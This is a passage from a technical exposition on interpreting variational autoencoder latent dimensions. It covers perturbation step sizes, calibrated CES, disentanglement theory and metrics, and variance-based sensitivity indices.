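
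gⱼ²σⱼ² + (β/2) (σⱼ² − ln σⱼ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to σⱼ² to zero gives

gⱼσⱼ = √(β/2) · √(1 − σⱼ²).

When σⱼ is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to that of Nakagawa and colleagues, who derive it by varying the decoder's slopes instead of σⱼ. The last factor also gives the example's exact figures, √(1 − 1/101) = 0.995 and √(1 − 1/5) = 0.894. If the decoder is steep in some dimension, noise there raises the reconstruction error more, so the encoder has to be correspondingly precise. A posterior standard deviation therefore measures the code's resolution, the shift that changes the output by about as much as the model treats as noise.

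The result depends on several assumptions:

- β/2 is much smaller than the variance of the data.
- σⱼ² is much smaller than 1 in active dimensions. Nakagawa and colleagues calculate that it falls below 0.1 once a dimension carries about 1.2 nats.
- The data lie on a smooth surface, and the model reconstructs them accurately.
- Training has reached the optimum.

Dimension 2 of the example carries only 0.8 nats, and the formula gives it a slope of 2.24 when the true slope is 2. The formula fails in passive dimensions such as dimension 3, where it would give a slope of 1 when the true slope is 0.

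Nakagawa and colleagues tested the formula on 50,000 artificial data points of 16 numbers each. They built the points from three independent variables with variances in the ratio 1:4:16, and the trained VAE gave each variable its own latent dimension. The squared slopes averaged 0.16, 0.73 and 2.92, in the same order as the variances. The squared output change for a posterior-sized step, divided by the predicted β/2, averaged 0.965, 0.925 and 0.972, close to the expected 1.

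The choice of step changed the ranking. The variable with the smallest variance came last with equal steps in the code and second with posterior-sized steps. The ranking from posterior-sized steps means very little, because the values' standard deviations across inputs were 0.05 to 0.16, larger than the gaps between the averages.

On CelebA they trained with a loss based on structural similarity, a measure of image difference that is closer to human judgement than squared error. The same ratio averaged 1.83 over the 26 active dimensions, well above the predicted 1, but its standard deviation between dimensions was only 0.13. When they changed the loss to count the error caused by noise in the code separately from the rest, the average was 0.92 and the standard deviation 0.04. This is good evidence that posterior-sized steps have nearly equal effects across active dimensions. The evidence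 for the exact size of the effect is weaker, because the measured size depended on how they wrote the loss. The effects are nearly equal in whatever distance the loss measures, so the changes in this experiment could still have differed in squared pixel difference.

Posterior-sized steps can also be too small to see. With a squared-error loss, such a step changes the whole image by a total length of about s√β, where s is the standard deviation of the noise the model assumes in each value. If the change is spread evenly over the 12,288 values of a 64 by 64 colour image, each value moves by about s√β/111, which is less than 1% of s when β = 1. A row of images spaced one posterior standard deviation apart may therefore look constant even though the dimension is strongly active.

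### Counting steps instead of measuring them

If a step of one posterior standard deviation has about the same effect in every dimension, the dimensions differ in how many such steps the data cover. In the three-dimension example, the standard deviation of the posterior means is 10 times the posterior standard deviation in dimension 1 and twice it in dimension 2. These ratios are the lengths of the two columns.

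The importance measure that Nakagawa and colleagues propose rests on the same idea. They stretch each latent axis until a step of 1 moves the output by 1, then estimate the variance of the data's codes along the stretched axis:

importance of dimension j ≈ (β/2) × average of 1/σⱼ² over the inputs.

For the example, this gives 101, 5 and 1, which are the variances of the data along the three directions. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would give the same numbers. Dimension 3 scores 1 even though it does nothing, so the measure only makes sense for dimensions that have already passed a test for being active.

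On the artificial data, the scores were in the ratio 1:4.4:17.7, close to the true ratio of 1:4:16. On CelebA, traversing the highest-scoring dimensions produced large changes in background brightness, face direction and hair colour. Traversing dimensions with middling scores produced smaller changes, such as in expression, and traversing a low-scoring dimension changed almost nothing.

The measure takes little compute because it needs only the encoder's outputs, but it therefore measures the decoder's behavior only indirectly. If training stops short of the optimum, σⱼ may not match the decoder's slope. The average of 1/σⱼ² also gives most weight to the inputs with the smallest σⱼ. A mixed dimension with σⱼ = 0.1 for half of the inputs and σⱼ = 1 for the rest would have an average of 50.5, although it does nothing for half of the data.

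### Steps that leave the data

A step that is too large gives the decoder a code unlike any it received in training. The decoder still produces an image, but that image shows how the network extrapolates, which may have nothing to do with what the dimension encodes for real inputs. (A code can also leave the data when each coordinate is ordinary taken alone, if the dimensions depend on one another.)

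Roy and colleagues revised CES to deal with this. Their calibrated version is

CESⱼ = average of (1/n) Σᵢ |Dᵢ(z̃ⱼ) − Dᵢ(μ)|,

where n is the number of outputs, μ is the list of posterior means for an input, and z̃ⱼ is the same list with coordinate j set to μⱼ + t · σeff. The multiplier t takes 51 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3. The effective deviation σeff is the larger of two numbers: the standard deviation of the posterior means over the dataset, and the typical posterior deviation in that dimension (the geometric mean of σⱼ over the inputs).

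They call this "posterior-calibrated", but in strongly active dimensions the dataset standard deviation is larger and sets the step. In the example, σeff is 0.995, 0.894 and 1. Before the division by n, calibrated CES is 14.9 for dimension 1 and 2.7 for dimension 2, compared with 16.65 and 3.27 for the original version. The correction is small because the codes are already spread about as widely as the prior.

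Roy and colleagues argue that the fixed range can test a dimension very many standard deviations from its mean, but neither of their two illustrations works. In one, they write that a dimension with a posterior variance of about 0.01 would be tested 300 standard deviations from its mean. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the value 3 is 30 standard deviations from a mean of zero. Dividing 3 by the variance instead would give 300.

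A step of 30 posterior standard deviations can still leave the code within the range of the training data. Dimension 1 of the example has a posterior variance of 0.01, so a step of that size from 0 reaches 3. Roughly one input in 750 has a code above 3 in this dimension, so the decoder is given a value that is rare but occurred in training. Whether a value is extreme depends on where the codes of other inputs lie, which the posterior deviation of one input doesn't measure.

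Their other illustration is a β-VAE dimension with σeff of about 0.1, for which the fixed range would overstate the effect tenfold. They call this common when the KL penalty is strong. But if the sampled codes have a variance of 1, the variance of the posterior means and the average posterior variance add up to 1, so the larger of them is at least 0.5. σeff then can't fall much below √0.5, or about 0.71, and the correction is at most about 1.4. (It can be somewhat larger if posterior variances differ greatly between inputs, because a geometric mean is lower than an ordinary one.)

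A tenfold correction requires both parts of the variance to be around 0.01 or less. The sampled codes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.14 at most, far narrower than the prior. A strong KL penalty makes this less likely, because it pushes the codes towards the prior and widens the posteriors. In the example, raising β from 1 to 4 widens the posterior deviation of dimension 2 from 0.45 to 0.89. Calibration is still a sensible precaution, because the codes of real models can fail to match the prior. However, Roy and colleagues don't report CES with a fixed range for the same models, so it is unclear how much calibration changed their results.

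### Calibrated CES on tables and images

Roy and colleagues used the new measure to ask whether findings about image VAEs carry over to tabular data, such as records of bank customers. They trained each of five architectures on four tabular datasets and dSprites, using three random seeds per combination, for 75 runs in total. Every model had ten latent dimensions and fully connected layers, and the β-VAE had β = 4.

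| Dataset | CES, standard VAE | CES, β-VAE | Squared error, standard VAE | Squared error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit Default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine Quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

The β-VAE's average CES was 0.043 on the tables and 0.133 on the images, but these averages depend on the units of the output. Doubling every feature doubles CES, and the experimenters scaled the continuous table columns to a variance of 1 but left the pixels at 0 or 1. Roy and colleagues consider comparisons between tables and images valid without conditions, because the formula doesn't depend on how anyone groups the features. Dividing by n does remove the effect of image size that made the original CES hard to compare, but it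 doesn't remove the effect of units. Comparing the β-VAE with the standard VAE on the same dataset avoids this problem. The β-VAE's CES was 79% of the standard VAE's on dSprites, between 22% and 54% on three of the tables, and less than 1% on Adult Income.

Practically every dimension of the β-VAE was passive on Adult Income. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of feature types in tabular data, but the cause may be simpler. If the loss adds up the squared error over all outputs, as the usual objective does, a dimension that improves thousands of pixels can easily reduce the error by more than its KL penalty adds to the loss. A dimension that improves a few columns of a table can reduce the error less, so the same β is in effect a stronger penalty. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because it used one value of β and one image dataset, both of which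 Roy and colleagues list as limitations.

On dSprites, the standard VAE has a mean squared error of 0.246 and the β-VAE has one of 0.260. Because the pixels are 0 or 1, a decoder that always outputs 0.5 would have an error of exactly 0.25. Unless the reported errors are on some other scale, neither model reconstructed the shapes well, and the small difference between them isn't good evidence that images protect a β-VAE from collapse.

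Across all 75 models, CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886, as expected if both mostly reflect how much the decoder uses its code. A decoder that ignores the code produces the same output for every input, so its error is high and its CES is zero. In the three-dimension example, raising β from 1 to 4 and then to 5 lowers the calibrated CES of dimension 2 (before dividing by n) from 2.7 to 1.3 to 0, and raises the average squared error along the same direction from 0.2 to 3.2 to 5.

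Roy and colleagues accept that poor reconstruction goes with low CES, but argue that CES also measures something else. On Credit Default, three architectures had reconstruction errors of about 0.25 and CES values of 0.157, 0.160 and 0.183, so CES may carry some information that the error doesn't, though not much. They also cite nine significant differences in CES between architectures as evidence that CES varies on dSprites, where the errors are similar. But those tests pool all five datasets, so they can't isolate the differences on dSprites. Roy and colleagues' advice to report reconstruction error alongside CES is sound, and it applies to the fixed-range version too.

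### What each step size is good for

The standard deviation of the posterior means is the best unit for comparing how much dimensions matter across a dataset. It matches how much real inputs differ in each dimension, and it shrinks to zero in passive dimensions. For a row of images, a range of two standard deviations on either side of the dataset mean covers most inputs without depending on the most extreme ones. If the codes are far from normally distributed, percentiles of the posterior means, such as the 1st and the 99th, are safer ends for the range.

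In active dimensions where the sampled codes have a variance near 1, steps based on the prior's standard deviation give nearly the same results as steps based on the codes' own. Prior-based steps also make traversals from different papers easier to compare. If the variance, which takes one line of code to check, is well below 1, a range of −3 to 3 will show mostly extrapolation.

Steps scaled to the posterior standard deviation are useful for studying how precise one input's code is. If a classifier's prediction from the code changes within one posterior standard deviation, the prediction depends on a distinction that the encoder can't reliably make for that input. These steps are a poor way to rank dimensions by output change, because training tends to equalize the steps' effects across dimensions.

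## Why one dimension sometimes carries one meaning

Each perturbation moves the latent code along one coordinate axis. If a model stores size and brightness along the diagonals between two axes, moving along either axis changes both properties, whatever the step size. Perturbing single dimensions is therefore informative only if training tends to align each axis with a single property. VAE training often does this, but it does so because the data vary more in some directions than in others, and those directions need not match the properties people would name.

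### Rotating the code

A standard normal prior has the same shape in every direction, so it doesn't favour any set of axes. Rotating every code about zero leaves the distribution of codes unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation generates exactly the same data. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the VAE objective doesn't change either, as long as the encoder's distribution for each input can rotate along with the code.

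In the three-dimension example, rotating the first two dimensions by 45 degrees gives a decoder with the columns

(7.07, 1.41, 0) and (−7.07, 1.41, 0).

Each rotated dimension's effect on the output has length √52, about 7.2, with 50/52, or 96%, of its squared effect on the first factor. Perturbing either dimension alone moves the first output number by about 7 and the second by only 1.4. Anyone who runs this test will probably report that both dimensions encode the first factor and almost miss the second, even though the rotated model generates the same data as the original and the second factor varies just as much.

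Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended this argument to any continuous prior with independent dimensions. The idea of their proof is to turn the prior into a normal distribution, rotate it, and turn it back:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, and then by the value that a standard normal distribution has at that percentile.
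2. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
3. Reverse step 1, which restores the original distribution.

The new code has the same distribution as the old one, but its dimensions are completely entangled with the old dimensions. A decoder that reverses the three steps before generating an output produces the same data. So no method that uses only the data can determine which code holds the true factors. The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the model or the data, and VAEs make one such assumption in the encoder.

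### How independent noise fixes the axes

The encoder of a standard VAE adds independent noise to each dimension, so its distribution can't rotate along with the code. Rolínek and colleagues showed that this choice, made for simplicity, breaks the rotational symmetry, which is why their title includes "by accident".

In the rotated example, the ideal distribution of codes for one input is a tilted ellipse with a standard deviation of 0.10 along one diagonal and 0.45 along the other. With independent noise, the encoder can only produce ellipses aligned with the axes. The best it can do here is a circle with a standard deviation of 1/√53, or about 0.14, which is too wide along the first diagonal and too narrow along the second.

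This mismatch costs about 0.86 nats per input. Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the data along the two original directions, here 101 and 5. For a 45-degree rotation, the cost is the logarithm of their ordinary average divided by their geometric average:

cost = ln [ ½(v₁ + v₂) / √(v₁v₂) ] = ln (53 / 22.5) ≈ 0.86.

The cost falls quickly as the two columns become more alike.

| Column lengths before rotation | Data variances | Cost of a 45-degree rotation (nats) |
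|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 101 and 5 | 0.86 |
| 10 and 5 | 101 and 26 | 0.21 |
| 10 and 9 | 101 and 82 | 0.005 |
| 10 and 10 | 101 and 101 | 0 |

With equal columns, the ideal distribution is a circle, so rotating it changes nothing and the axes are arbitrary. Columns of 10 and 9 are nearly as bad, because a gain of 0.005 nats barely pushes training toward one angle over another. Two properties that affect the output about equally are therefore the most likely to be mixed.

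Rolínek and colleagues' argument also applies to nonlinear decoders. They split the reconstruction error into the error that remains when the decoder receives the posterior means and the extra error caused by noise in the code. For two columns of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, whether orthogonal or rotated, the extra error is ℓ₁²σ₁² + ℓ₂²σ₂². If the KL penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂, the smallest possible extra error is 2ℓ₁ℓ₂σ₁σ₂, so the best code has the smallest product of column lengths. That product is 20 in the original example and 52 after rotation, so rotation makes the smallest extra error 2.6 times as large for the same σ₁σ₂.

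Geometry explains why training favours orthogonal columns. Two columns span a parallelogram, and rotating the code doesn't change its area. The product of the side lengths is at least the area, and equals it only when the parallelogram is a rectangle, so the product is smallest when the columns are orthogonal. In a nonlinear decoder, the same reasoning applies to the columns of the Jacobian at each input, so training favours locally orthogonal columns. The proof treats the decoder as linear across the range of the noise, assumes the dimensions split cleanly into active and passive, and minimises the logarithm of the extra error, summed over inputs, instead of the error itself.

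Their experiments support the mechanism but show that real decoders are only roughly orthogonal. On dSprites, they measured how far the columns of each decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal, with 0 meaning exactly orthogonal. A β-VAE averaged 0.76, a plain VAE 1.08 and an ordinary autoencoder 1.62. When they let the β-VAE's encoder output Gaussians with correlated dimensions, the distance rose to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder.

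### Scoring the match with known factors

Researchers can measure orthogonality on any decoder, but they need labeled data to check whether a dimension matches a known factor. Two common scores for this match are DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap (MIG).

DCI comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, and stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The experimenter trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j. Dividing each dimension's importances by their total gives shares Pᵢⱼ. With K factors, the disentanglement of dimension i is

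Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

which is 1 if the dimension helps to predict a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each dimension by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across the dimensions, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

MIG comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*. For each factor, it takes the two dimensions with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

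MIG = average over factors of (highest − second highest) / entropy of the factor.

The division puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 for factors with a fixed set of possible values.

In the three-dimension example, the original code has a DCI disentanglement of 1. After the 45-degree rotation, both dimensions are equally useful for predicting both factors, so DCI and MIG are both 0. In the decoder, however, 96% of each dimension's squared effect is on the first factor. Both scores measure what the encoder stores, so they can disagree with the results of perturbing the decoder's input.

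Disentanglement metrics can also disagree. If one dimension stores both size and shape and no other dimension stores either, MIG can be high because each factor has a clear best dimension, but DCI disentanglement will be low because that dimension predicts two factors.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) used these scores to test the role of independent noise. The experiment replaced the independent bell curves in a β-VAE's encoder with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can bend a bell curve into almost any shape. The rest of the architecture and the training procedure stayed the same. Averaged over ten seeds, DCI fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 and from 0.23 to 0.06 on the same datasets.

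Three other scores also fell on both datasets. A flow changes more about the encoder than whether its noise is independent, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of independence. But Rolínek and colleagues' tilted ellipses change the encoder much less, and they lowered a variant of MIG on dSprites from 0.33 to 0.12.

### What the disentangling objectives add

Several models add to the VAE objective in order to separate the factors more reliably. Their additions are easiest to compare after splitting the KL penalty, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

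average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior and p is the prior. The first part is the mutual information between input and code. The second part is the total correlation, which is zero if the dimensions are independent across the dataset. The third part measures how far the distribution of codes in each dimension is from the prior.

A β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β. In the three-dimension example, increasing β to 4 leaves the mismatch from a 45-degree rotation at 0.86 nats, but its contribution to the objective becomes about 3.4. A higher β can therefore strengthen the preference for aligned axes, though it also raises the penalty on information.

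The other objectives try to discourage dependence between dimensions without an equal penalty on information:

- FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keeps the ordinary KL penalty and adds an extra multiple of the total correlation. To estimate it, they train a classifier to distinguish real codes from codes in which they have shuffled each dimension separately across inputs.
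- β-TC-VAE, from Chen and colleagues, puts extra weight on the total correlation within the split above and estimates it from each training batch.
- DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, penalises covariances between dimensions, as well as variances that differ from 1. One version uses the posterior means, and the other uses sampled codes.

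These additions do little to penalize the rotation in the example, because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance gives independent normal variables again. The mismatch between the encoder's circle and the tilted ellipse leaves a total correlation of only about 0.005 nats, which would need a weight of roughly 160 to match the 0.86 nats that the rotation already adds to the loss.

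Total correlation is more useful if the factors aren't normally distributed. Suppose two independent factors are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The pairs fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. If one rotated coordinate is at its extreme, the other must be zero, so the rotated dimensions depend on each other. Total correlation detects this dependence, but a covariance penalty doesn't, because the covariance is still zero.

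Simon and colleagues point out that training also pushes ordinary normalizing flows towards independent dimensions, yet they generally don't disentangle. Independence across the dataset therefore can't fully explain why VAEs do.

Locatello and colleagues' study suggests that the choice among these objectives matters less than their designers hoped. They trained more than 12,000 models with six objectives on seven datasets, varying the penalty strength and the random seed. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed, so a model with a poor setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier seed. Most objectives also made sampled codes less correlated, but not the posterior means, which perturbations usually start from.

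They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The use of a FactorVAE or a β-TC-VAE is therefore weak evidence that any particular dimension has a single meaning.

### Directions of large variance and human concepts

Even perfectly aligned axes follow only the directions in which the data vary. Suppose two lamps light a wall, and each data point records the brightness of its left and right halves. One unit of lamp A adds 3 to the left half and 1 to the right, and one unit of lamp B does the reverse. The lamps vary independently with variance 1, and both measurements have noise with variance 1.

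The two lamps' effects, (3, 1) and (1, 3), aren't orthogonal, so a VAE would learn one dimension for the total brightness of the wall and another for the balance between left and right, with columns of length 4 and 2. Most people would instead describe these data with one number per lamp. A code with one dimension per lamp would generate exactly the same data, but its loss would be about 0.18 nats higher per input. Perturbing the learned dimensions would correctly show that they control brightness and balance, but it would not reveal that the data came from two lamps.

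The success of VAEs on standard datasets might therefore depend on the factors happening to lie along the right directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by changing the images without changing the factors behind them. They trained the same β-VAE several times and picked the runs with the best and worst MIG. They then trained a network to calculate a faint pattern from each image's true factors and add it to the image, so that the worst run's code became better for reconstruction and the best run's code became worse. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3DShapes.

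New models trained on the changed images had much lower MIG scores. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues also trained models on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Model | dSprites, original | dSprites, pattern | dSprites, noise | 3DShapes, original | 3DShapes, pattern | 3DShapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
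| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The results on 3DShapes are convincing because the pattern lowered every VAE's score, while random noise lowered none. On dSprites, random noise caused some of the same drop, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the pattern did. The scores of permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in a sequence, barely changed, so the factors were still recoverable.

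Stronger penalties recovered some of the lost MIG, but mostly in models that had already stopped using some of the dimensions needed to represent every factor. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the original benchmarks. A clean traversal on dSprites or 3DShapes is therefore poor evidence that the same architecture will give clean dimensions on, say, medical scans.

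### Assumptions that make factors recoverable

Researchers have recently studied, in theory, what must be true of the data for the factors to be identifiable. Factors are identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data equally well have the same factors, except for their order and the scale of each one.

Simon and colleagues' main assumption is that, at every point, each factor moves the output in a direction orthogonal to the others. They also assume that the true generator is smooth and invertible, and that it meets a technical condition excluding structure visible only when several factors change together. Under these assumptions, they prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one is normally distributed. The restriction on normal factors matters because, when two of them have columns of equal length, as in the earlier table, rotating them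 leaves the factors independent and the columns orthogonal. The original axes then can't be distinguished from the rotated ones.

Their second result replaces independence with the assumption that every combination of factor values can occur within a bounded range. They use the position of a ball on a field to show why orthogonality isn't enough. Horizontal and vertical position are orthogonal coordinates, but so are distance and direction from a fixed point. On a rectangular field, every combination of horizontal and vertical position is possible, but some combinations of distance and direction are not, because the ball can be further away toward a corner than toward a side.

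To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without an orthogonality penalty failed to recover the factors, while flows with one often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors depended on one another. The generators that produced the data satisfied the theory's assumption, so the experiments show that the penalty works when the assumption holds, but not that it commonly holds.

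Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem is compatible with the result that Simon and colleagues present as a challenge to it. The theorem allows any generator, whereas the new result excludes most generators by assumption. The two lamps violate that assumption, but the wall measurements alone cannot reveal this, because a model with orthogonal columns fits them equally well.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) instead defines factors by which outputs they affect. Under its strictest condition, no two factors affect the same output, such as a pixel. A weaker condition is based on how many outputs respond to each latent direction, counted as nonzero entries in the Jacobian. There must be fewer nonzero entries when the code is described in terms of the true factors than in any description that mixes them.

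In the three-dimension example, the original Jacobian has two nonzero entries and the rotated one has four. Such a condition would reject the rotation even if both columns had the same length, a case where a VAE's independent noise has no effect. It also assumes almost nothing about how the factors are distributed. Matthes and colleagues note that orthogonality, by contrast, is never enough without assumptions about the distribution, even for generators that preserve all local distances.

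These conditions suit separate objects better than properties of one object. Shadows, reflections and one object partly hiding another break the strictest condition, and an object's size and colour affect many of the same pixels. Matthes and colleagues therefore allow a factor to consist of several dimensions, such as everything about one object. Their theorems then identify the group as a whole, but not the meaning of any single dimension in it. The conditions also require that no factor can be split into independent parts, and that the learned decoder satisfies the same kind of independence as the true generator.

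*From Core to Detail* takes the orthogonality assumption to photographs. In this paper, Galperin and Köthe (2026) train a normalizing flow with as many latent dimensions as input values and add the penalty

Σⱼ ln (length of column j) − ln (volume that the columns span).

The penalty is zero when the columns are orthogonal. In the three-dimension example, using the two active columns, it is ln(20/20) = 0 before the rotation and ln(52/20), about 0.96, after it. If orthogonal columns have equal lengths, rotating them doesn't change the penalty, so it doesn't favor one rotation over another, and the same is true of a VAE. After training, Galperin and Köthe rank the dimensions by a quantity that equals the average log column length up to a constant. They prove that for a linear decoder the method reduces to principal component analysis.

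On small CelebA images, the leading dimensions controlled properties such as head pose, and others changed only a few pixels, such as those around the eyes. Many more dimensions reappeared across training runs than in tuned VAEs. When Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fully connected network learned the same features, so they came from the data, not from built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

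Repeatable features may still not match the factors that people label. With the penalty weight that gave the most repeatable features on CelebA, the flow's DCI on dSprites was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for a β-TC-VAE. On 3DShapes the flow scored higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.42. Galperin and Köthe say they aim for features that training finds consistently because the true process behind natural images is unknown. They also say their method doesn't yet work across data with several separate classes.

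### Assigning meanings during training

If labels are available, the experimenter can choose what some dimensions should mean. Ganguli and colleagues centre the prior of each reserved dimension on a known physical quantity. Their method, Aux-VAE, also adds penalties based on correlations between powers of the labels and powers of the posterior means. One penalty favours correlation between each reserved dimension and its own label. The others discourage correlation with other labels and keep the labelled quantities out of the remaining dimensions.

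One test of Aux-VAE used simulated images of galaxies generated from five quantities, including radius, brightness and the blur of the telescope. The score divides each label's highest correlation with any dimension by the sum of its correlations with all dimensions. With all five labels, Aux-VAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.48 for a β-VAE that had no labels. On dSprites, the scores were 0.83 and 0.26. Part of this advantage comes from Aux-VAE's training penalties, which target the same correlations that the score measures. Traversals check the decoder separately, and moving the reserved dimensions changed properties such as the galaxy's radius as expected.

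Ganguli and colleagues also used perturbations to find out which dimensions encode unlabelled information. They added random noise to either the reserved dimensions or the remaining ones, decoded 1,000 test images, and measured how similar the results were to the originals. When the model had all five labels, noise in the remaining dimensions had no noticeable effect. When it had labels only for brightness and blur, the same noise greatly reduced similarity, because those dimensions now had to represent the galaxy's shape and size. The labels fixed the meaning of the reserved dimensions but did not make the remaining ones any less entangled.

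Gradient routing assigns meanings by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) tested this on an ordinary autoencoder for handwritten digits. The decoder always received the whole code, but training signals reached the encoder only through the first half of the code for images of 0 to 4, and only through the second half for images of 5 to 9. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. The method determined which half of the code stored which digits, but not what any single dimension within a half encoded.

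## When dimensions act together: what changing one at a time misses

Even when training has aligned an axis with a single property, perturbing it shows its effect only at the current values of the other dimensions. The result can mislead if two dimensions interact, if several dimensions together represent one property, or if the dimensions depend on one another across the dataset. The examples in this section are invented, and their figures are calculated, not experimental results.

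### Dimensions that interact

Suppose some feature Y of the output, such as how far a shadow extends to the left or right, equals z₁z₂. If we start from the zero vector, moving only z₁ to 3 leaves Y at 0, and so does moving only z₂. Anyone who tests one dimension at a time from there will conclude that neither affects the shadow, but moving both to 3 raises Y to 9.

Variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can measure such joint effects. They start from how much Y varies when all the inputs vary. If the inputs are independent of one another, the variance splits into parts, as *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026) sets out for engineering models:

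Var(Y) = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d.

Vᵢ is the variance due to input i alone, Vᵢⱼ is the additional variance due to i and j in combination, and so on up to all d inputs together. The first-order index of input i is its own share,

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(Y), with Vᵢ = Var(E[Y | zᵢ]).

The total index Tᵢ, which *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) also describes, is the sum of the shares of every part that involves dimension i, alone or in combination with others.

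If Y = z₁z₂ and the inputs are independent standard normals, the expected value of Y given z₁ is 0 for every value of z₁. V₁ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is V₂. All the variance is in the interaction term V₁₂, so both dimensions have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. The decoder in the three-dimension example is linear, so it has no interactions and each dimension's two indices are equal. With variances summed over the three outputs, the indices for the three dimensions are 0.96, 0.04 and 0.

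### The case against one-at-a-time designs

Statisticians have long objected to experiments that change one input at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that such designs are inefficient, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats the argument. If the possible inputs form a cube with the base point at its centre, moving one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. The tested points don't fill the sphere either, because they all lie on the axes.

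If the decoder is linear, one traversal per dimension is enough, so Saltelli (2016) is too strong as a general claim when it compares changing one input at a time to total blindness about what a model does when all its inputs can move. Saltelli and colleagues do make an exception for models proven to be linear. The codes of a VAE also don't fill a cube evenly, so a given share of the cube's volume needn't contain the same share of the data.

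But the objection does apply to a traversal from the zero vector. If ten dimensions each follow a standard normal distribution, only about one code in 5,650 has all nine of the fixed dimensions within half a standard deviation of zero. The traversal therefore tests the decoder in a region where almost no inputs are encoded.

Starting from many encoded inputs solves much of this problem. Saltelli and colleagues count a method as global if it takes steps from many points in the input space, even if each step changes only one input. CES meets that standard because it averages over the dataset. The table shows what averaging can and can't reveal by comparing the product z₁z₂ with a simple sum.

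| Result for dimension 1 | Y = z₁ + z₂ | Y = z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change for a step of 1 from the zero vector | 1 | 0 |
| Average change for a step of 1, over many base codes | 1 | 0 |
| Average squared change for a step of 1, over many base codes | 1 | 1 |
| First-order index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the squared changes detects the effect that was missed at the zero vector. But the average is the same for the sum and the product, so it shows that z₁ matters, not whether its effect depends on z₂. A histogram of the individual changes would differ between the two functions, since a step of 1 in z₁ always changes the sum by 1 but changes the product by z₂. Still, a wide histogram doesn't prove an interaction, because Y = z₁² also responds differently at different base points. Plotting the changes against z₂ would distinguish that case from an interaction.

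Some perturbation studies come close to measuring the total index already. If the experimenter replaces zⱼ with a random draw from its own distribution, as Leeb and colleagues do, and the dimensions are independent, then

Tⱼ = average squared change in Y / (2 Var(Y)).

Estimating first-order indices takes extra decodes. A standard design estimates both first-order and total indices for d dimensions with N(d + 2) decodes, where N is the sample size. With ten dimensions and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 images, which takes little compute for most VAE decoders.

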